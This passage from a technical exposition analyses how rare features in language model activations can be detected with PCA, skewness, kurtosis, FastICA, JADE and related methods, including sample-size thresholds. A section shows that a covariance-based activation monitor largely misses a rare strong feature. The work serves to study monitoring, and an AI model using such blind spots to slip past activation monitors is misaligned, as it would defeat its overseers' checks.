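which is exactly the excess kurtosis derived above. In the example, $\beta\approx0.01$ and $\kappa_4(h)\approx9{,}995$, which again gives 0.98. The left-hand expression also appears in a bound that Székely and colleagues prove on how well polynomial tests can distinguish such data from Gaussian noise.

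Whitening also removes the variance signal, which falls from seven standard errors to zero. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) use the same model in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* and point out that no method based only on the first two cumulants, including PCA, can then find $v$. Linear autoencoders, networks trained to compress and rebuild data using only linear operations, have the same limitation. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) extends the model and analyzes when nonlinear autoencoders can recover the direction.

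The formulas agree, but the published theorems do not automatically apply to a rare feature. Székely and colleagues assume that $h$ is symmetric, whereas $b$ shifts activations in only one direction. They expect their techniques to extend to variables with a non-zero third cumulant, but warn that the amount of data needed may differ. Their main experiments, like those of Ricci and colleagues, use a variable that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This corresponds to $p=1/2$, where excess kurtosis is negative.

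### Scoring one firing input

A covariance-based monitor would give an input containing this feature only a slightly raised score. Its projection onto $v$ is around 10, which adds about 100 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. (If the fitted covariance includes the feature's own 1% of variance, it adds 99.) But the other 4,095 directions contribute noise. Without the feature, the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of

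$$\sqrt{2d}=\sqrt{8{,}192}\approx90.5 .$$

The firing input is therefore only about 1.1 standard deviations above average, even though it lies ten standard deviations out along $v$.

This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, but firing inputs are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber detections. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs, the monitor would catch about 11 of the 100 firings in a million inputs and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If $v$ were known, a detector could flag inputs whose projection onto $v$ exceeds 5. It would catch practically every firing, with less than one false alarm expected per million inputs.

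A feature of strength $a$ raises the squared distance in $d$ dimensions by $a^2/\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations. To raise it by three standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions, the feature would need a strength of about 16.5.

### Weak features

Kurtosis loses its advantage when the feature is weak. The table keeps $p=1/10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and gives the size of each effect in standard errors, again assuming $v$ and the background variance are known.

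| Strength $a$ | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 13 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 40 | 200 |

For rare features, the kurtosis effect is about $a^2/\sqrt{12}$ times the variance effect when both are measured in standard errors. The two effects are equal at $a\approx1.86$, and variance gives the stronger signal when $a$ is smaller. At $a=1$ neither effect is detectable in a million activations. The activations where the feature fires overlap almost entirely with the background, so raising them to the fourth power amplifies the noise more than the feature.

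Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit*, analyze two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, a setup that includes the rare-feature model as a special case. They compare two ways of estimating the direction that best separates the clusters. One maximizes squared excess kurtosis without labels, and the other, linear discriminant analysis, uses each point's cluster label. For large samples in a fixed dimension, they derive how many times larger the variance of the kurtosis estimate is than that of the labeled estimate.

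At $p=1/10{,}000$, their formula gives about 1.15 for $a=10$ and about 60,000 for $a=1$. Not knowing which activations the feature fired on therefore increases the data needed by about 15% for a strong feature, and by a factor of tens of thousands for a weak one. These ratios apply once there is enough data to locate the direction approximately, which may itself take a very large sample.

### Common features

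At a fixed strength, making a feature rarer does not always increase its kurtosis. The next table uses $a=10$ throughout.

| Firing rate $p$ | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.001 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0.098 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 3.5 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.211 | 17.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0 | −1.8 |

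Excess kurtosis peaks when $p$ is close to $1/a^2$, which is about 1% here. If the feature is rarer than that, most of the variance comes from the background, and excess kurtosis falls in proportion to $p$. Excess kurtosis also falls as the feature becomes more common, because the feature adds variance and each firing is then fewer standard deviations from the mean.

Excess kurtosis reaches zero when $6p(1-p)=1$, at

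$$p=\frac12-\frac1{\sqrt{12}}\approx0.211,$$

a value that *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) traces to work by Preston in 1953. At this firing rate excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, whatever the strength of the feature. Between 0.211 and 0.789 it is negative along $v$, so a search for the largest kurtosis would avoid the feature. This explains the usual rule, stated in *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021), that minimizing kurtosis finds clusters of similar size and maximizing it finds outliers. Radojičić and colleagues maximize squared excess kurtosis instead, which works on both sides of the zero but remains very inefficient near it.

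PCA makes this blind spot less of a problem for monitoring. A strong feature that fires on 21% of inputs multiplies the variance along $v$ by almost 18, so PCA would find it easily against a white background. But PCA may miss it if the background has even larger variance in other directions, and will miss it if the data are whitened first.

### Too few firings

No statistic can reveal a feature that is absent from the sample. If $p$ is one in a million and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the expected number of firings $np$ is 1, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Similarly, *Skewness and kurtosis as locally best invariant tests of normality* (Takemura, Matsui and Kuriki, 2006) notes that if the contaminated fraction is much smaller than $1/n$, the sample almost certainly contains no contaminated data.

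If a feature of strength 10 fires once, it raises excess kurtosis along $v$ by about 0.01, or two standard errors. A search over many directions would find larger fluctuations by chance. A single firing at strength 50 would raise it by about 6, which is easy to detect, but one extreme activation cannot show that the direction represents a recurring property of the inputs. Even with several firings, the kurtosis estimate is rough. For strong features, its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, or 50% with four firings. Collecting more activations helps because the expected number of firings grows with the sample.

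### What skewness adds for one-sided features

The feature in the model only pushes activations towards $+v$, so it makes their distribution lopsided as well as heavy-tailed. Skewness detects this asymmetry and is less dominated by single extreme values than kurtosis is, since a firing at strength 10 adds 1,000 to the sum of cubes but 10,000 to the sum of fourth powers. Skewness can also detect the feature at firing rates where excess kurtosis is zero. In the table above, it is 1.3 at such a rate, while excess kurtosis is −1.8 where skewness is zero. At least one of the two is non-zero for every firing rate strictly between 0 and 1, which is why Radojičić and colleagues also study a weighted combination of them.

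Skewness does not help detect a feature that pushes equally often in both directions. If $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $p/2$ each, and 0 otherwise, the third cumulant is zero and the fourth is $a^4p(1-3p)$. The fourth cumulant is also zero at $p=1/3$, where $b$ has the same form as Forré's three-valued variable with zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis.

For weak one-sided features, skewness is the better choice. At $p=1/10{,}000$ and $a=1$, the formulas of Radojičić and colleagues give skewness a variance about 20,000 times that of the labelled method, and kurtosis about 60,000 times. At $a=10$ the order reverses, with factors of about 3.1 for skewness and 1.15 for kurtosis. Takemura and colleagues study tests of whether data are Gaussian when the mean and scale are unknown. They prove that if only the mean varies between observations, and does so asymmetrically, skewness gives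 the most powerful test in the limit of very small shifts. That limit describes a weak feature with a fixed firing rate. The theorem does not cover strong features whose firing rate approaches zero, so it does not show that either skewness or kurtosis is the best possible test for them.

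## How ICA and related methods search for non-Gaussian directions

A rare feature greatly affects kurtosis only along directions close to its own direction $v$, which is unknown when the feature has not yet been found. So independent component analysis and related methods start from a trial direction and adjust it until the projected activations are as non-Gaussian as possible.

### Why random directions reveal little

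A cruder search would draw directions at random and keep those with unusual histograms. In high dimensions almost none of the histograms would be unusual, a phenomenon that Diaconis and Freedman analyzed in 1984. The kurtosis formula for independent whitened coordinates, $\sum_j w_j^4k_j$, gives a sense of the size of the problem. For a random unit vector, $w_j^4$ averages $3/(d(d+2))$, so the excess kurtosis averages

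$$\frac{3\bar k}{d+2},$$

where $\bar k$ is the mean excess kurtosis of the coordinates. If all 4,096 coordinates are Laplace, every axis has excess kurtosis 3, but a random direction has only about 0.002. Its projection adds up thousands of small independent contributions, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is nearly Gaussian.

Even without independence, most projections look Gaussian if most of the whitened activations have similar lengths and most pairs of them are nearly perpendicular. If the lengths vary a lot, a random projection looks like a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. For example, if the standard deviation of the squared length is half its mean, a typical random direction has excess kurtosis of about 0.75, even if no direction is special. Moderate kurtosis in every direction is therefore evidence of varying lengths rather than of a feature.

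### The ICA model

ICA assumes that each centered activation is a mixture of hidden quantities called sources:

$$x-\mu=As=\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j s_j .$$

The sources $s_1,\dots,s_d$ are statistically independent, and the mixing matrix $A$ has columns $a_1,\dots,a_d$. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate the model with two people talking in a room that has two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to separate the voices without knowing the weights. For activations, $s_j$ would be the strength of a feature in one input and $a_j$ the feature's direction. The basic model has as many sources as dimensions and no noise term.

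Whitening simplifies the problem. We can give every source variance 1 by absorbing its scale into $a_j$. The whitened activation is then $z=Bs$ for some unknown matrix $B$, and since $z$ and $s$ both have identity covariance,

$$I=\mathbb E[zz^{\mathsf T}]=B\,\mathbb E[ss^{\mathsf T}]\,B^{\mathsf T}=BB^{\mathsf T}.$$

So $B$ is orthogonal, and only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) remains unknown. A general $d\times d$ matrix has $d^2$ free numbers and an orthogonal one has $d(d-1)/2$, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as solving half the problem. With $d=4{,}096$, whitening reduces the unknowns from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. PCA leaves the rotation undetermined. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that the stronger requirement of independence removes this freedom.

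### Why at most one source may be Gaussian

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. If $A$ is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, any transformation that makes the outputs fully independent recovers the original sources, apart from their order, sign and scale. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, which gives a simpler proof, Comon derived this result from the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

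To apply this result, write the outputs as $y=Cs$, with $C$ invertible, and suppose that the outputs are independent and at most one source is Gaussian. Any source that appears in two outputs must be Gaussian, so each non-Gaussian source appears in only one. No two non-Gaussian sources can appear in the same output, or $C$ would not be invertible. If there is a Gaussian source, it must appear in the one remaining output. It cannot also appear in another, because the two outputs would then be correlated. Each output is therefore a constant multiple of one source.

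The argument fails with two Gaussian sources, because any rotation of the pair gives another independent pair. The same problem arises in the rare-feature model, which has $d-1$ Gaussian directions and one non-Gaussian direction, $v$. The ambiguity affects only the Gaussian directions, so ICA can still identify $v$, but the axes it returns for the background are arbitrary and carry no information.

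ICA still leaves the order, sign and scale of its components undetermined, which matters when interpreting the results. The components have no natural order, unlike principal components, which are ranked by variance, but one can sort them by kurtosis. Their signs are arbitrary, but for a rare, one-sided feature the skewness shows which end means "feature present". Every source has variance 1 by convention, so the length of $a_j$ gives the feature's scale.

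### Independence and non-Gaussianity

The standard measure of dependence is mutual information, which is zero only when the outputs are independent. Its link to non-Gaussianity goes through entropy $H$, a measure of unpredictability. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the shortfall $J(y)=H(y_{\text{Gauss}})-H(y)$, called negentropy, measures how far $y$ is from Gaussian. Here $y_{\text{Gauss}}$ is a Gaussian with the same covariance as $y$. Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

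$$I(y)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\Big(\sum_j\log\sigma_j^2-\log\det\Sigma_y\Big)}_{\text{correlation}}+J(y)-\sum_j J(y_j),$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the outputs and $\sigma_j^2$ are their variances. No invertible linear transformation changes $J(y)$. Dependence therefore has two adjustable parts, one for correlation and one for the non-Gaussianity of the individual outputs, as Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, found. Whitening makes the correlation term zero. After that, the most independent outputs are those with the largest total negentropy.

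Estimating negentropy requires estimating the full density of each projection. Practical algorithms instead average a chosen function $G$, called the contrast function, over the projected data and compare the result with the average for a Gaussian.

### FastICA step by step

FastICA is a widely used algorithm for this search. Its basic form, as Hyvärinen and Oja present it, finds one direction at a time:

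1. Center the activations.
2. Whiten them to get $z$.
3. Choose a random unit vector $w$.
4. Replace $w$ with

$$w^{+}=\mathbb E\big[z\,G'(w^{\mathsf T}z)\big]-\mathbb E\big[G''(w^{\mathsf T}z)\big]\,w,$$

   using averages over the sample.

5. Remove from $w^{+}$ its projections onto the directions already found, then divide it by its length.
6. Stop if the new and old vectors point along the same line, so that the absolute value of their dot product is almost 1. Otherwise return to step 4.

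The first term of the update pulls $w$ towards activations with large projections. If the activations were Gaussian, this term would equal $\mathbb E[G''(w^{\mathsf T}z)]\,w$. The second term subtracts this Gaussian contribution, so the two terms cancel on purely Gaussian data, apart from sampling error.

Hyvärinen and Oja derive the update by approximating Newton's method, which normally requires inverting a large matrix at every step. In whitened data, they approximate this matrix by a multiple of the identity, which is trivial to invert. The update has no step size to tune. With kurtosis as the contrast, each step near the solution roughly cubes the error if the data follow the ICA model. Language model activations may not follow it, and researchers have had to modify FastICA to make it converge on these activations.

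Step 5 works because independent sources correspond to perpendicular directions in whitened space. Finding directions one by one lets errors in early directions carry over to later ones. An alternative is to update all directions together, as the rows of a matrix $W$, and then replace $W$ with $(WW^{\mathsf T})^{-1/2}W$, which makes the rows perpendicular without giving priority to any of them.

Many users also discard the lowest-variance principal components during whitening. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend this to reduce noise and overfitting, but it would also remove a rare feature that lies along one of those directions.

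A direction $w_j$ found in whitened space corresponds to two different vectors in the original activation space. The feature's own direction is $a_j=ED^{1/2}w_j$, and the vector used to measure the feature's strength in an activation is $ED^{-1/2}w_j$. They point the same way only if $w_j$ combines only principal components of equal variance.

### One update by hand

A small example has 64 points in two dimensions, with 36 at the origin, 6 at each of $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and one at each of the four corners $(\pm2,\pm2)$. The points have mean zero and identity covariance. The two coordinates are independent, and each has excess kurtosis 1, so ICA should recover the coordinate axes.

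With $G(u)=u^4/4$, which is the kurtosis contrast, the update is

$$w^{+}=\mathbb E\big[z\,(w^{\mathsf T}z)^3\big]-3w .$$

Start from $w=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The points $(\pm2,0)$ have projections $\pm1.6$, whose cubes are $\pm4.096$. Multiplying each cube by its point gives $(8.192,0)$ every time, so the twelve points add $(98.304,\,0)$. In the same way, the twelve points $(0,\pm2)$ add $(0,\,41.472)$. The corners $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ have projections $\pm2.8$ and add $(87.808,\,87.808)$, and the other two corners add $(0.256,\,-0.256)$. Dividing the total by 64 gives $(2.912,\,2.016)$, and subtracting $3w=(2.4,\,1.8)$ leaves

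$$w^{+}=(0.512,\,0.216).$$

After division by its length, the new direction is $(0.921,\,0.389)$.

| Updates | Direction $w$ | Angle to nearest axis | Excess kurtosis along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.800, 0.600) | 36.9° | 0.54 |
| 1 | (0.921, 0.389) | 22.9° | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.075) | 4.3° | 0.99 |
| 3 | (1.000, 0.0004) | 0.02° | 1.00 |

The first update gave exactly $(0.8^3,\,0.6^3)$. In general, for independent whitened sources, the kurtosis update changes each coordinate $w_j$, measured along the source axes, to $k_jw_j^3$. Cubing shrinks small coordinates much more than large ones, so the largest soon dominates. If the kurtoses differ, the search ends at the source with the largest starting value of $\sqrt{|k_j|}\,|w_j|$. A search started at exactly 45° in this cloud would never move, but a random start has zero probability of landing on that line.

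If the data consist of a single rare feature plus Gaussian noise, $k_j=0$ for every coordinate except the one along $v$, and one update with exact averages would land on $v$. But a random start in thousands of dimensions has a tiny overlap with $v$, and cubing makes it far smaller, so the sample has to be large enough for this signal to exceed the sampling noise.

### Kurtosis or log-cosh

Kurtosis is easy to analyze, but a single extreme activation can dominate it. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as

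$$G(u)=\log\cosh u,\qquad G'(u)=\tanh u,\qquad G''(u)=1-\tanh^2u .$$

For large $|u|$, log-cosh grows roughly linearly, so an activation ten standard deviations from the mean contributes about 9.3, compared with 10,000 under the fourth power. The update uses the derivative of log-cosh, $\tanh$, whose magnitude never exceeds 1, and this limits how much one activation can change $w$.

This robustness also makes rare features harder to detect, because their firings affect the statistic much as outliers do. The next table compares the feature from the earlier example, which fires about 100 times at strength 10, with a single activation at strength 50, each in a million otherwise Gaussian activations. Both columns show the departure from the Gaussian value in standard errors, for a known direction and with the projection rescaled to variance 1.

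| Unusual activations | Kurtosis | Log-cosh |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at strength 10 | 200 | 27 |
| 1 at strength 50 | about 1,300 | 9 |

Kurtosis ranks the isolated activation far above the recurring feature. Log-cosh ranks the feature higher, but its signal for the feature is about seven times weaker than kurtosis's. An investigator looking for recurring features in data with a few extreme activations has reason to prefer log-cosh. Kurtosis has the advantage when the extremes are of interest or a feature is barely detectable.

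Almost any smooth, even function that is not quadratic can serve as a contrast. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a source's direction is a local maximum or minimum of $\mathbb E[G(w^{\mathsf T}z)]$ whenever

$$\mathbb E\big[s\,G'(s)-G''(s)\big]\neq0 .$$

For the kurtosis contrast, this quantity is the source's excess kurtosis, which is why the contrast cannot detect a feature that fires on 21% of inputs. Other contrasts also fail for some distributions, but generally different ones, so searching with more than one contrast reduces the chance of missing a source.

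### Searching without assuming independence

Searching for non-Gaussian directions also makes sense without the ICA model. Projection pursuit, which Hyvärinen and Oja trace to Friedman and Tukey in 1974, looks for interesting directions without assuming anything about how the data arose. Huber argued in 1985 that the Gaussian is the least interesting distribution, which leads to the same measures of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses. Hyvärinen and Oja conclude that the algorithm returns independent components if the ICA model holds and projection pursuit directions otherwise.

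The algorithm can return components that are not independent, with no sign of the failure in its output. Take the earlier example of three coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, whose product is always $+1$. Any two of them determine the third, so they are not independent. Yet the excess kurtosis along a unit vector $w$ is $-2\sum_jw_j^4$, the same as for three independent coin flips. FastICA with kurtosis therefore returns the three coordinates as its components. A search using skewness would instead find the direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, where skewness is about 1.15, and the equivalent directions through the other three clusters.

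Non-Gaussian component analysis, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2006, builds the possibility of dependence into the model. It assumes that the data have an arbitrary distribution within some unknown subspace and independent Gaussian noise in the remaining directions. The goal is to find the subspace. For whitened data and any smooth function $h$ whose averages exist, the vector

$$\beta(h)=\mathbb E[z\,h(z)]-\mathbb E[\nabla h(z)]$$

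lies inside it, because the two terms cancel along every Gaussian direction. Choosing $h(z)=G'(w^{\mathsf T}z)$ turns $\beta(h)$ into the FastICA update. A single update from any starting direction therefore gives a vector in the subspace, up to sampling error, and PCA on many such vectors can estimate the whole subspace.

This method suits features that tend to fire together or exclude each other, as related properties of a text often would. But it does not identify which directions within the subspace are the features, so interpreting them individually takes a further step.

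### JADE

JADE (joint approximate diagonalization of eigenmatrices) finds all the directions at once and works with fourth-order joint cumulants. For a symmetric matrix $M$ and whitened data, define

$$Q(M)=\mathbb E\big[(z^{\mathsf T}Mz)\,zz^{\mathsf T}\big]-\operatorname{tr}(M)\,I-2M .$$

If the ICA model holds and $b_j$ are the columns of $B$, then

$$Q(M)=\sum_j k_j\,(b_j^{\mathsf T}Mb_j)\,b_jb_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

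The source directions are eigenvectors of this matrix for every choice of $M$. JADE computes $Q(M)$ for a set of matrices $M$ and searches for the rotation that makes all the results as close to diagonal as possible. Because of sampling error and departures from the model, usually no single rotation makes them all exactly diagonal.

If the sources have different kurtoses, the single matrix $Q(I)$ is enough to separate them, because its eigenvalues are the kurtoses $k_j$. This amounts to comparing the covariance with a second measure of spread, an approach that invariant coordinate selection generalizes. In the two-dimensional Laplace cloud, both kurtoses are 3, so $Q(I)=3I$ and its eigenvectors don't identify the axes. JADE resolves such ties by using additional matrices.

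FastICA and JADE use the same information in different ways. Setting $M=ww^{\mathsf T}$ and multiplying $Q(M)$ by $w$ gives FastICA's kurtosis update. JADE does not depend on a starting direction, but the computation it needs grows quickly with dimension. There are about 293,000 distinct fourth-order cumulants in 50 dimensions and 12 trillion in 4,096. Using JADE on a large model's activations would require greatly reducing their dimension first, and PCA, the usual method, could discard the rare features.

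### Sparsity or independence

A source is sparse if it is close to zero most of the time. In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues argued from work on brain scans that two popular ICA algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, succeed because they find sparse components, not because they find independent ones. Calhoun and colleagues replied in 2013 that the experiments did not establish this, and that the algorithms do look for maximal independence.

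A cloud of four equally likely points, $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$, shows that sparse coordinates can differ from independent ones. It is a rescaled version of an example that Hyvärinen and Oja use to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. The coordinates are sparse because exactly one of them is zero at every point, but this also makes them dependent. After a 45° rotation, the coordinates are $\pm1$ in all four combinations, so they are independent but never zero.

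Excess kurtosis is $-1$ along the original axes and $-2$ along the diagonals. An algorithm that maximizes the absolute value of kurtosis, as FastICA does, selects the diagonals, which are the independent coordinates. An algorithm that assumes heavy-tailed sources and maximizes kurtosis itself selects the original axes, which are the sparse coordinates. Hyvärinen and colleagues ran FastICA on mixtures of two uniform sources, which are not sparse, and it found a source direction in two updates. The objection therefore applies to algorithms with a built-in preference for heavy tails, but not to FastICA in general. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that maximum likelihood ICA, which is equivalent to Infomax, gives completely wrong results if it assumes the wrong kind of source.

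Rare features are sparse whether or not they are independent, so finding them with ICA is not evidence of independence. Independence is also hard to test afterwards. If two independent features each fire on one input in 10,000, they will fire together an average of 0.01 times in a million inputs. A sample of that size can be enough to detect features that fire together more often than chance, but it is too small to detect features that do so less often.

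### More sources than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most $d$ components. If a layer represents more than $d$ features, the appropriate model is overcomplete ICA, in which $A$ has more columns than rows. $A$ then has no inverse, so $x-\mu=As$ has no unique solution for $s$, even when $A$ is known exactly.

Sparsity provides a way to choose among the solutions. Suppose that the sources have Laplace distributions with variance 1 and that the activation also contains Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The most probable sources are then those that minimize

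$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu-As\rVert^2+\sqrt2\,\sigma^2\sum_j|s_j| .$$

In this sparse coding objective, the first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation, and the second penalizes large source values, which drives many of them to exactly zero. Sparse autoencoders have a similar goal, but they use a trained network to compute $s$ in one pass instead of solving a minimization problem for every activation. With $d$ sources and no noise, $s=A^{-1}(x-\mu)$ is the only solution, and fitting $A$ by maximum likelihood becomes ordinary ICA with a Laplace source distribution.

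When there are more sources than dimensions, having at most one Gaussian source is also no longer enough to guarantee that $A$ can be uniquely recovered, as Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovery in this overcomplete case, with a proof based on linear spaces of rank-one symmetric matrices. A particular algorithm may still fail to recover $A$ when the condition holds.

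The angle between features also affects what a kurtosis search can find. Suppose two equally strong rare features sit in white Gaussian noise and barely change the covariance. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles from the search direction $w$ to the features' directions, excess kurtosis is roughly proportional to $\cos^4\theta_1+\cos^4\theta_2$. When the features are 60° apart or less, this sum has a single peak halfway between them, so the search returns one direction that matches neither. When they are 80° apart, the sum has two peaks, each about 0.3° from a true direction. Separate runs could then find both features, but FastICA usually requires its directions to be perpendicular, which would leave the second one about 10° off.

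## How much data the search needs

A million activations are more than enough to test a known direction. In the running example, a feature of strength $a=10$ fires on one activation in 10,000, and with a million activations the excess kurtosis along its direction $v$ is 200 standard errors above zero. A search must find $v$ among all the directions in 4,096 dimensions, and some of the others look unusual by chance in a finite sample. It needs enough data for $v$ to look more unusual than any of them.

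### The visibility threshold for PCA

Suppose the background is white and a feature raises the variance along $v$ from 1 to $1+\beta$. With unlimited data, $v$ would be the first principal component for any positive $\beta$. In a finite sample, the measured variance differs between directions even for pure noise. When $n$ and $d$ are both large and $n>d$, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance of white noise fill the interval from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For a million activations in 4,096 dimensions, this interval runs from 0.88 to 1.13. If $\beta=0.01$, the feature's variance of 1.01 is well inside it.

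PCA can detect the feature only if

$$\beta>\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved it for Gaussian data with complex values and conjectured that it also holds for real values. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, who cite an earlier version of that work, proved it for real data and for many non-Gaussian distributions. They show that the largest sample eigenvalue approaches

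$$\begin{cases}\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 & \text{if }\beta\le\sqrt{d/n},\\[4pt](1+\beta)\left(1+\dfrac{d}{n\beta}\right) & \text{if }\beta>\sqrt{d/n}.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, this limit is the same as for pure noise, so the eigenvalue does not reveal the feature. The limits are accurate at moderate sizes. For a direction of variance 4, with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the predicted sample eigenvalue is 4.67. In simulations, Baik and Silverstein observed 4.59 with Gaussian entries and 4.67 with entries of $\pm1$.

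The first principal component is equally uninformative below the threshold. According to *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, it becomes perpendicular to the true direction as the dimension grows. Above the threshold it turns towards $v$ gradually. A formula that Debashis Paul derived for Gaussian data gives its squared overlap with $v$ as

$$\frac{1-d/(n\beta^2)}{1+d/(n\beta)}.$$

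Solving the threshold for $n$ gives $n>d/\beta^2$. In the example $\beta\approx0.01$, so PCA needs about 41 million activations, which would contain about 4,100 firings. With twice as many activations, the overlap would be about 0.7, and with ten times as many, about 0.95. The rare-feature model does not quite meet Baik and Silverstein's conditions, because the coordinate along $v$ has a different distribution from the other coordinates. But thousands of firings are enough to estimate the variance along $v$ well, so the threshold should be about the same.

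PCA needs much less data to find more common features. If the same feature fires on 1% of activations, $\beta$ is about 0.99 and PCA needs only about 4,200 activations. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) shows that PCA finds directions with a very large variance $\lambda$ once $d/(n\lambda)$ is small, which can happen even with fewer activations than dimensions.

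### Spurious kurtosis in pure noise

Kurtosis has a different problem with chance, which a short calculation shows. Take $n$ activations of white Gaussian noise, pick any one of them, $x_i$, and let $w=x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert$ be its direction. The projection of $x_i$ onto $w$ is its full length, about $\sqrt d$, and the fourth power of this is $d^2$. Averaged over the sample, this one activation adds $d^2/n$ to the fourth moment along $w$. The other activations are independent of $w$ and contribute the Gaussian value of 3. The excess kurtosis along $w$ is therefore about

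$$\frac{d^2}{n},$$

although the data contain no structure at all.

With a million activations in 4,096 dimensions, this spurious value is about 17, compared with a true value of 0.98 along $v$. Each activation gives a direction that looks far more non-Gaussian than the feature does. An exhaustive search, meaning one that finds the direction of highest sample kurtosis, would return one of these directions.

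The spurious value falls below 0.98 at about 17 million activations, or 1,700 firings. A reliable search would need somewhat more data, because the longest activations in a sample this large have spurious values about a quarter above the typical value.

*Approximating the moments of marginals of high-dimensional distributions* (Vershynin, 2009) uses the same argument to show that estimating moments of order $m>2$ accurately in all directions at once takes at least on the order of $d^{m/2}$ samples. Vershynin also proves that that many samples are enough if none is much longer than $\sqrt d$ and the projections have bounded moments of order $4m$. For kurtosis ($m=4$), this means on the order of $d^2$ samples. The condition on length matters because an activation twice as long as the others produces 16 times the spurious kurtosis. To deal with this, Vershynin leaves the longest samples out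 of the average.

The floor of $d^2/n$ comes from using a plain average. Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Sums of Independent Matrices and Simple Tensors*, cites a result by Mendelson that a robust estimation procedure can reduce the error in every direction to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac dn\log\frac nd}.$$

For a million activations this is about 0.15, ignoring an unknown constant, so an exhaustive search with a robust estimate might find the feature in the original sample. But the formula may be too optimistic here, because robust estimators limit the influence of extreme values, and a rare feature's firings are extreme.

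Reducing the dimension also lowers the minimum number of activations needed. A million would be enough in fewer than about 990 dimensions, provided that $v$ lies in the retained subspace. PCA does not ensure that it does.

Single activations also distort a search by skewness. The direction of one activation has a spurious skewness of $d^{3/2}/n$, which is 0.26 in the example, compared with a true value of 0.098. A million activations are still too few, but the shortfall is much smaller than for kurtosis. Ordinary sampling noise also matters at this scale, so an exhaustive skewness search would probably need several million. Such a search works only for features that push activations mainly one way.

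### When kurtosis needs less data than PCA

The two thresholds lead to a rule of thumb. For a strong feature that adds little variance, $\beta\approx a^2p$ and excess kurtosis is about $a^4p$. PCA requires $\beta>\sqrt{d/n}$, and an exhaustive kurtosis search requires $a^4p>d^2/n$, so

$$n_{\text{PCA}}\approx\frac{d}{a^4p^2},\qquad n_{\text{kurtosis}}\approx\frac{d^2}{a^4p},\qquad \frac{n_{\text{kurtosis}}}{n_{\text{PCA}}}\approx dp .$$

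The strength cancels out, and kurtosis needs fewer activations when $p<1/d$. This is a heuristic estimate, not a published theorem. It assumes a white Gaussian background, plain sample kurtosis and a search that always finds the highest value.

The next table gives the requirements for $d=4{,}096$ and $a=10$, without the small-variance approximation.

| Firing rate $p$ | Activations, PCA | Firings, PCA | Activations, kurtosis | Firings, kurtosis |
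|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.41 million | 410 | 2.0 million | 2,000 |
| 0.00024 (about $1/d$) | 6.9 million | 1,700 | 7.2 million | 1,800 |
| 0.0001 | 41 million | 4,100 | 17 million | 1,700 |
| 0.00001 | 4.1 billion | 41,000 | 170 million | 1,700 |

The kurtosis search needs about $d^2/a^4$ firings of a feature, and this number is roughly the same at every firing rate. PCA needs more firings as the feature becomes rarer, because the variance from each firing is averaged over more background samples.

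### What an efficient algorithm can find

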